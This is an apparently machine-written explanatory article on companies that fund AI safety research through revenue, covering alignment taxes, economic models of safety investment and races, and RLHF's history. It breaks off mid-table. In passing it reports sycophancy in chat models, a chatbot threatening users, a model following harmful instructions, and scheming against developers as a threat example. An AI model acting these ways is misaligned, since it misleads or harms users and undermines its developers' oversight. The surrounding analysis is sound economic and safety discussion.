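# Business models that tie commercial revenue to AI safety research

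## How a company can earn money from safety research

Some companies try to make money in a way that also produces AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm might come from accidents, deliberate misuse or misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research aims to prevent this by making systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

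Alignment research is currently funded by foundations, government grants and the AI labs' own budgets, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Customers are an obvious additional source of money, if there is something to sell them.

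### Eric Ho's list

In December 2023 Eric Ho posted *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a list of eleven ideas for companies. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, an AI recruiting firm that had raised about $80 million, and had left it out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Most of the ideas are products or services for businesses that build or use language models: testing software, audits, expert data labelling, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and monitoring (checking a system's actions or internal activity while it is in use). Another is software for looking inside AI models, and Ho later co-founded Goodfire, which sells such software.

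Under "Build capabilities, do research", Ho proposed a different kind of company. It automates an ordinary job and does safety research because the automation will not work without it. Its customers pay to have the job done and may have no interest in AI safety.

Ho, who knew recruiting well as the founder of RippleMatch, first gives the example of a recruiter's phone screen. Software that decides which applicants go forward would need to be highly explainable, especially about bias. Explainability is the ability to give people usable reasons for a system's particular decision. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them, and the employer wants to know that the decision wasn't based on age or race.

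The post treats explainability and interpretability as the same thing, as many people do, but the difference matters for the business. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, as opposed to its inputs and outputs. A firm can generate reasons for a decision afterwards without any such study. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, finds that these after-the-fact methods dominated explainability research there in 2021 and 2022, and that only the 2026 revival (11 papers, up from 2 the year before) came from methods that probe a model's internals. So an employer could insist on explanations without giving the recruiting company any reason to study its model's internals.

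The second example is talk therapy. To make sure an automated therapist reaches the right conclusions, the company would need scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two older definitions that differ slightly. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 were concerned with making good use of limited human attention, and Bowman and colleagues in 2022 with supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. An automated therapist with many clients has the first problem, since no clinic could read every session. It has the second, harder problem only if it becomes a better therapist than the people checking it. According to the same paper, there is no known documented case of a frontier developer,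 a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, using scalable oversight protocols in production. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, comes closest to being a company built on this idea.

Ho's main worry was finding "a space where safety research is truly linked to the success of the business". The discussion under the post shows how easily people can assume this link. One commenter suggested that Inflection, then building a companion chatbot, was already such a business because companionship resembles therapy and its head seemed to care about safety, and Ho agreed. Neither reason is evidence that Inflection's sales depended on oversight research.

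### Why start a company at all

A nonprofit could do the same research without having to find that space. The usual argument for a company is, first, that it can raise more capital. BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* (2026) puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, and notes that one startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year. Ho guessed, based on finance and cybersecurity, that companies would come to spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Marius Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) makes a similar comparison with IT security, which is 5 to 10% of the IT market, but adds that the share for AI safety could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy.

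Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research was then turning from a nonprofit project into a company, expected that a group with largely automated safety research could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that venture investors would, on average, provide that much faster than philanthropists. Companies can also offer early employees equity, which nonprofits can't.

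BlueDot argues that a company finds out if nobody wants its product, whereas a grant-funded group can carry on for years by persuading grantmakers. Grant-funded groups also depend on a small number of donors. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022.

I don't think the feedback argument carries as much weight as its supporters put on it.

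Sales show that customers want a product, and they may want it for reasons unrelated to preventing a catastrophe. BlueDot runs an incubator and says at least four startups came out of its strategy course, but it concedes that markets are terrible at pricing safety.

Ho recommended incorporating as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. Ho wrote that stronger safeguards might be preferable, but that investors would be wary of unusual governance after that autumn's turmoil at OpenAI. This legal form gives directors freedom to spend on research, but the company must still find customers to pay for it.

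### Taxes and windfalls

An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. James Brady of Elicit defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to increase its net profit over the next 3 to 12 months. If the expected effect on profit over that period is negative, the investment is a tax.

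This test is demanding because research that takes until the third year to pay for itself counts as a tax, however profitable it becomes. The test also depends on what the company expects, and founders can be wrong about the profit, the alignment or both.

A safety technique that makes small models worse at a task can make larger ones better at it. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) gave language models a prompt that steered them towards being helpful, honest and harmless, then tested them on two sets of Python coding problems. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

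### Five links between revenue and research

A windfall can reach a company by several routes, and some companies fund safety research with no windfall at all. The links between revenue and research are these:

1. The research improves the company's own product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, began as a safety technique. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, judge that its largest benefit to companies is a more helpful model. Customers pay for the better model and need not know what made it better.
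2. The company cannot sell its product without the research. Ho's recruiter and therapist belong here, provided that buyers or regulators really would refuse a system that nobody can explain or supervise.
3. The research becomes a tool for sale. Interpretability software and monitoring for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement) are examples, and the buyers are AI developers and the businesses that use their models.
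4. The company sells assurance, which is evidence from audits, tests, certificates or insurers that a system meets a stated standard. The buyer often wants it in order to convince somebody else, such as a client or a regulator.
5. Profit from other work pays for the research. Nothing technical connects the two, and the owners simply choose to bear the cost, with the danger that the company drifts towards whatever earns the money.

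A company can use several of these business models at once. For example, a frontier developer may use alignment research to improve the model it sells, and spend some of the revenue on research that customers won't notice.

### Two questions to ask of every model

If a company funds safety research with profit from other work, stopping the research would save money without reducing revenue. If the research improves the company's own product, revenue would probably fall slowly as competitors caught up. A company that sells safety tools could keep selling its existing tools for a while, and for longer if the models they work on change little. In assurance, better research could even lose an evaluator business, because customers may prefer an easy test. Delaney and colleagues warn that outside evaluators have a reason to be lenient if AI companies would rather hire lenient ones.

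Products said to require safety research deserve the most skepticism, because that is the strongest claim. A recruiting company may need explainability but no new research on it, if textbook methods already satisfy its clients and their lawyers. Its revenue then depends on safety in some sense, but not on continued research.

Whether the research customers pay for also reduces severe risks depends on transfer, the degree to which work on today's commercial problems also reduces risks from more capable future systems. Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds. Transfer in time requires that future systems resemble present ones closely enough for today's methods to carry over. Transfer in problem space requires that the problems with many buyers, such as models leaking a company's private data, resemble the dangerous ones, such as a model inside an AI lab that schemes against its developers. Both kinds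 seem plausible for access controls, since the restrictions that stop a malicious employee would also hinder a misaligned model. Hobbhahn says the case for safety products depends on the transfer assumption, and accepts that anyone who thinks safety requires theoretical breakthroughs first should reject that case. Hobbhahn thinks monitoring, which Apollo sells, is the product most likely to transfer, but acknowledges that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

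What buyers want partly overlaps with what safety requires. Casper and Mindermann describe doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to adopting them, so a company that settled those doubts would have customers. They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A company might therefore do good by getting known methods into use, without doing new research.

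The worst harms mostly fall on people who are not party to the sale, so its price doesn't reflect them. Economists call a harm or benefit of this kind an externality. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) applies the idea to companies that hand resources to AI agents. When a misaligned agent diverts those resources in ways that also harm other firms, the investors who paid for it may not bear all of the losses. An employer will pay to avoid a discrimination suit but has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would strike everyone, including its competitors.

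The timing of demand makes this worse. Andon Labs (2025), a startup founded to work on AI safety, expects people to pay for solutions once they start to feel the problems, most of which it says are still in the future. That is a sensible account of how markets form, but if people start paying only after a catastrophe, the money will come too late to prevent it.

The safety research that AI companies publish gives some idea of where commercial interest leads. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback, the area that most clearly improves the product, accounted for 39% of them, and interpretability for 24%. They found only one paper that built small demonstrations of misaligned behaviour for study, and none on risks from interactions between AI systems or on containing models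 that developers cannot trust. The count is now old and misses unpublished work, and the interpretability share may reflect Anthropic's values more than any company's pursuit of profit. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies chose research for its usefulness to customers.

Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund that backs AI safety companies, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that these companies must become profitable if safety is to spread. But he thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems. The formal economic case is also limited so far. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how profit can lead firms to invest in safety against lower-impact errors, but does not show this for catastrophic risks.

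## When profit alone pays for safety: an economic model

Tsoy's model has one provider, which sells access to a language model, and several competing client firms that use it. In the example, the clients are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider and the agencies pay for safety only when it raises their profits.

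Events happen in four stages:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using data from its own business.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Tsoy works backwards from the last stage, because each decision depends on what the participants expect to happen next. In the basic version, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but it invests in safety because the agencies will pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents.

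### What accidents cost

Each firm's cost of producing one unit of output, before it pays the access fee, is

c = a + b/(n_eff)^β

The symbols mean the following:

- c is the cost per unit, including the expected cost of accidents.
- a is what the unit would cost with perfect safety training. It includes accidents that no amount of training prevents.
- b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and so measures how much a firm suffers from an undertrained model.
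- n_eff is the effective amount of safety training, counted in data points.
- β is the speed at which accidents fall as the data grow. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the avoidable cost.

The formula borrows its shape from neural scaling laws, which are regularities in how a network's errors decline as its training data grow. The provider's training and the firm's own training combine like this:

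n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ

Here k is the number of data points the firm collects, n is the number the provider collects, and the 1 is the model's safety before anyone trains it further. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task. If ρ is 0.5, then 9,999 data points from the provider do as much for a travel agency as 100 of its own. But the provider's data also help its other clients, which the agency's data do not. Each data point costs the firm λ and the provider λ_p.

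Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. Any alignment tax is already included in *a*. This generous assumption matters a lot for the comparison with racing models below.

### A simplified example

The following illustration leaves out the provider and the competitors. A single firm uses its model Q times and pays κ for each safety-training example. It chooses the number of examples, n, to minimise the sum of its accident and training costs:

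Q·b/n^β + κn

The firm should keep buying examples until the next one costs as much as the accidents it prevents. That happens when βQb/n^(β+1) = κ, which gives

n* = (βQb/κ)^(1/(1+β))

With Q = 1,000,000 uses, b = $1, β = 0.5 and κ = $1, the firm buys about 6,300 examples. Its avoidable accidents then cost about $12,600, compared with $1 million if it had bought only one example.

Now suppose accidents do three times as much harm as the firm pays for, because the rest falls on people who can't make it pay. Counting all the harm, the best number of training examples is about 13,100. Going from 6,300 to 13,100 would cost about $6,800 and prevent about $11,600 of harm, but it would save the firm only about $3,900, so the firm stops at 6,300. It does a lot of safety work without anyone forcing it to, but still a bit less than half of what it should.

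### Competing firms and an underpaid provider

In Tsoy's full model, each client firm aims for a total amount of safety training equal to

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

This is the example's formula, with A (the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs) in place of Q. The firm subtracts what the provider has already supplied and buys the rest.

It follows that as long as the client firms still do some training of their own, extra safety work by the provider does not change how safe the finished product is, because the firms cut back on their own work to save money. The provider makes the product safer only if its work goes beyond the level of safety the firms were already aiming for.

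Competition leads the firms to aim for more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. That firm gains from the switch, but the industry as a whole does not. As a rough guide, Tsoy's formulas imply that when five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 0.5, each aims for about 76% more safety training than would maximise industry profit.

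Once the benefits to customers count as well, the same five firms fall slightly short of the best level of safety, and two competing firms always do. Adding competitors doesn't make each firm aim for more safety, because more rivals mean thinner profits and less reason to invest.

These comparisons leave out the harm that accidents do to customers. When Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of training can go up or down. It can go down because safer models lower firms' costs, so firms sell more, and more sales can lead to more accidents because training can't prevent them all.

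The provider's training benefits all of its clients, so its incentive to invest grows with their number. But it receives only part of the benefit through fees, which it negotiates after it has already paid for the training. If it charges by subscription, captures half of the gain, and has ρ = 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the client firms are adding to its training. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains alone.

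In that situation the shortfall wastes money, because every client pays separately for training the provider could have done once. If the clients do no training, the finished products can be less safe. The provider invests more under a subscription than under a fee per token (a small chunk of text that a language model processes), because a fee per token raises the clients' costs with every sale.

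A startup that sells safety training or tools to many businesses would probably face the same difficulty as Tsoy's provider. Its customers may gain far more from its work than it can charge them.

Competition among several providers would not change investment levels much, according to Tsoy. It gives clients a better alternative when bargaining, which lowers fees. But this requires some obstacle to switching, since providers would otherwise undercut each other until none made a profit. Clients who use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, must do all the additional safety training themselves, and the total amount of training is generally lower.

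### Standards, subsidies and liability

A minimum safety standard for the finished product has no effect if firms already meet it. A stricter standard raises safety, and the provider invests at least as much as before. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation can reduce safety. That model had a single client firm and so no competition between clients.

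A minimum standard for the provider's model is less powerful because the client firms respond by cutting their own training. The finished product improves only if the standard exceeds the level they were aiming for. If a regulator sets either kind of standard too high, the firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

Higher fines for accidents increase b and therefore investment, but they also reduce profits. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, if the regulator can fund them. If the client firms do their own training, the regulator should subsidise them, because a modest subsidy to the provider would replace some of the clients' spending. If they do none, the subsidy should go to the provider. Tsoy suggests the regulator could recover part of this subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit, which would overcome their failure to pay the provider jointly.

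If a regulator moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and investment and profits stay the same. Adding new liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest. Investment rises if training can prevent most of these accidents, and may fall if it can't.

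All of these results assume perfect enforcement. Tsoy supposes that a regulator can design a proper audit and back it with large enough fines, a strong assumption given how hard it is to measure the safety of current models.

### Why catastrophic risks are harder

None of Tsoy's results cover catastrophic risks. A travel agency whose chatbot holds a million conversations will see many mistakes and can measure whether more training reduces them. But nobody can measure β for a disaster that has never happened. A company that neglects precautions against such a disaster may see only higher profits for years until it happens.

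Most of the harm would also be an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists externalities among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage, and gives the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. Companies have even less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Courts could in principle make companies pay for this harm. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do this, because injuries are hard to trace to a particular design choice and because developers, application builders, businesses and users share responsibility. AI agents add to these difficulties.

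Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause. A company with $10 billion in assets that risks doing $1 trillion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount. If the formula from the simplified example applied here, the company would buy less than 5% of the safety training it should.

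Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, identifies several further problems in the frontier AI industry:

- A serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each has too little reason to prevent it.
- Founders of young, venture-backed companies tend to be overconfident.
- Safety research has high upfront costs, and much of the benefit goes to competitors.

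Trout concludes that market forces discipline companies better for small risks and accidents that harm their own users than for catastrophes that harm other people. Trout works for an AI insurer and favours compulsory insurance. The earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also favours it, and proposes that developers be liable regardless of fault, up to a cap, as nuclear operators are.

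The point about competitors matters especially for companies that hope to fund research. The firms in Tsoy's model buy more data for existing training methods. A travel agency can keep its data to itself, but a company that discovers a better way to detect deception in AI systems may struggle to stop others from using the idea. The model therefore doesn't show that profit would pay for safety research, even in the cases where it pays for safety.

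### When safety slows a developer down

Competition helps safety in Tsoy's model because an agency with a safer chatbot wins customers. But it can harm safety when companies are racing to build the most capable AI system. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this tradeoff. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning the race, while more safety makes a disaster less likely. If there is a disaster, nobody wins and everyone pays a cost. The amount of safety that a developer gets is

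s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

where s is the odds of not causing a disaster, X_s is the computing power spent on safety, p is the system's performance, A is how productive safety work is (unrelated to Tsoy's A), and α is how well safety scales with computing power. The exponent θ is the strength of the tradeoff. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Performance itself grows with the computing power spent on it, with an exponent β.

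Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%. If θ is 2, they fall by about 29%, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the world less safe exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

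Subsidies are therefore riskier here than in Tsoy's model. Tsoy's regulator subsidises safety training, whereas subsidised computing power can equally go into performance. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because it puts that developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. But Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy can make things worse by intensifying the race, even when it goes to a developer somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals. The tradeoff between safety and performance is not inevitable, and they point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe. Techniques that make a model both safer and more useful would also weaken the tradeoff.

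A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much competition speeds up development. It models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the model, labs that race take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6%.

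Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce danger for a lab to accept the delay. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, where about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule requires a reduction of 0.0025, which compensates for receiving the profits later. A racing lab requires about 0.083. It requires an extra 0.005 because it ignores the danger it creates for the other two labs, and about 0.075 more because it could lose the prize by delaying.

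These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so it can't show whether demand for safe products would slow the labs down.

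I find the response to better safety research the most worrying result for safety companies.

If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept working at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond to the lower danger by moving more computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tests, this shift cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

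A cautious lab can't reduce the risk much alone either. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

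Safety work also competes with paying customers for computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that a lab could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by diverting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. The services customers received during the period would be worth 11.5% less. In the model, a regulator imposes this choice, and a company that cared only about profit would have little reason to make it.

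Self-interest can restrain a race between firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader can do better by pausing until the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

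Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy about new capabilities makes it harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. But the firms weigh only their own lost profits. A danger too small to make them slow down could still be far too large for everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took losses to society into account. In the model, safety also improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, so neither has to decide whether to pay for it.

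## Alignment research that makes the product better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of alignment research that customers ended up paying for. Researchers worried about misaligned AI helped make it practical, and the leading developers now use it to train their chatbots.

### How the method began

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. Many tasks have no score, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer who writes a reward formula for these tasks will often get it slightly wrong, and the robot will then maximise the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. The paper links this difficulty to the concerns about misalignment that Nick Bostrom, Stuart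 Russell and others had raised.

Their solution was to learn the reward from people. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It assigns each clip a total reward R, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

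The reward model predicts which of two clips of the system's behaviour a person will prefer. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 50% if the two rewards are equal, and 73% if clip 1's reward is higher by 1. While the reward model learns, the system practises getting as much predicted reward as it can. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to specify in a formula.

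Paul Christiano explained the motive in a retrospective post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected the simplest workable approach to alignment to involve training an AI towards actions that people rate highly. He also expected the basic version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start fixing its problems.

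### What the 2022 experiments found

OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they produced the new model, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
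3. The model practised on about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often in tasks such as summarising (21% against 41%). The additional training for the largest version used less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

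Alignment training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a decline known as an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step reversed most of the decline, though InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax depended on model size, as it had in the prompting experiment by Askell and colleagues. After this training, small models did worse on a wide range of tasks. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before without worked examples, and equally well with them. Models that had already specialised in code got better at programming.

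Anthropic's study also separated helpfulness from harmlessness, two goals that the word "alignment" tends to merge. Some contractors asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so that the researchers knew what to train against. A reward model trained mostly on one group's choices did much worse than chance at predicting the other group's. Chatbots trained only for helpfulness were also far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Larger reward models were better at handling both goals at once.

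The difference between helpfulness and harmlessness matters for the business case because users pay for helpfulness, while harmlessness often protects other people. The first version of OpenAI's InstructGPT shows what happens when a developer trains mainly for helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was usually following instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to be toxic, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

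Companies still have some reason to train for harmlessness. Delaney and colleagues point out that an offensive chatbot damages its developer's reputation. This gives developers a reason to prevent harms that attract publicity, but not those that nobody can trace to the chatbot.

### Learning to please

People sometimes approve of the wrong things, and a model trained on their approval learns those too. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility, which probably led the contractors to reward hedging.

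A more serious example is sycophancy, in which a model repeats back the answer the user seems to want. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models and found that the more capable ones were generally more sycophantic. Training on human feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the trend was nearly the same among base models, which haven't had that training. But a company that trains on users' approval has little commercial reason to remove sycophancy that users enjoy. Ouyang and colleagues foresaw a similar conflict, in which a business customer wants a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, but those people would rather leave.

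Chat models are also less well calibrated than base models. Ren and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.5% larger on average after chat training.

### How much money the method made

Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared shortly after ChatGPT launched, and a long argument followed about how much human feedback had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought training on human feedback was not yet very important to profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A critic replied in the comments that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its public chat interface and to people not having noticed how good language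 models had become.

Christiano and the critic ended up closer to agreement than they began. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once it was clear that the critic was counting all investment in AI, which the critic estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

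The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, training with human feedback could determine whether a company can sell a product, but the guess is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Christiano's main defence against the charge of speeding up AI was that other people would have adopted the method anyway as it became more useful. That is plausible, but it also reduces the credit that safety researchers can claim for the method's benefits. The more profitable an alignment technique is, the less its development depends on people who care about safety. Safety researchers can still claim credit for the head start the method gave to harder research, and Christiano rests much of his case on this. Proposals for supervising more capable systems, such as having AI models debate in front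 of a human judge, use the same techniques. He also warned against treating every improvement in human feedback as progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show which important failure their work would help prevent.

### The negative alignment tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued that the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that alignment could make a system more capable. People usually describe the best possible alignment tax as zero.

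AE Studio argues from the premise that the race towards more powerful AI will continue whatever safety researchers do. If so, a safety technique that reduces performance will lose out to alternatives that don't, but one that improves performance will spread even among companies that don't care about safety. AE Studio's main example is human feedback, which it describes as imperfect and unlikely to work for much more advanced systems. The ideal would be a technique that eliminates the risk of catastrophe and that nobody could compete without.

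The replies under the post raise several objections:

- **The gain may come from only part of the technique.** If a company told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the model would probably become no less capable, and many users would like it better. The harmlessness training would then still be a tax.
- **The money has other uses.** If a company could improve its model more cheaply some other way, spending on alignment is a cost even when it improves the model a little.
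- **The technique may hide problems.** Human feedback removes behaviour that people can recognise as bad, which may make a model look safer than it is. AE Studio answered that the training does stop models from explaining to anyone who asks how to make anthrax. Christiano had considered a similar worry, and replied that researchers can still train models without human feedback and study those.
- **The average effect is the wrong thing to measure.** Alignment work might on average make AI more useful while the easiest dangerous system remains easier to build than the easiest safe one.

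The last and most important objection is that even if the average alignment tax is negative, companies could still have a reason to skip the technique that matters most. For example, this would happen if nine out of ten alignment techniques improved the product, but the tenth, which prevents a disaster, made the system slower and more expensive. AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it was interested specifically in techniques that draw developers away from dangerous designs. Human feedback has not been shown to do that.

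*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) models mathematically when an alignment tax should arise. It assumes that a neural network represents safety and each of its capabilities as directions in a space that has more dimensions in larger models. If the safety direction is at an angle α to a capability's direction, the tax rate for that capability is cos²α. The rate is 0.25 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, where training can make the model safer without affecting the capability.

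Some of the overlap is accidental, because a small model has to crowd many directions into little space. If m capabilities have nothing to do with safety, the total tax rate is roughly

τ = τ₀ + m/d

where τ₀ is the overlap that comes from the tasks themselves. With 100 unrelated capabilities, the accidental part is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. This would explain why Anthropic's larger models paid less. But τ₀ stays the same however large the model becomes. Overlap can also be helpful, since improving a capability makes the model safer if the two directions partly agree. Young's theory is so far a set of predictions, and the most useful one for a company is that a tax which stops shrinking as models grow reflects a real conflict between safety and that capability.

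AE Studio returned to the subject in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025), which compares alignment to solar power. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, so even people who don't care about the climate buy them. The post lists ten recent techniques as evidence that alignment can become profitable in the same way. At least four of them are mainly ways to make models better at mathematics, common-sense questions or planning.

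The analogy between alignment research and solar power has a problem, because safety benefits are harder to verify. A solar panel replaces coal whatever the buyer's motives, and anyone can measure the emissions. A model that makes fewer mistakes in mathematics is a better product, but not obviously a safer one. One reader asked whether a government that subsidised alignment could tell when a company was passing off ordinary product development as safety work.

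### When a safety test measures capability

Ren and colleagues tried to find out how often safety tests have this problem. They took twelve ordinary tests of language models, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated the single combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, as each model's capability score. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety tests.

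In the table below, a higher score on any test means a safer model. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 89% |
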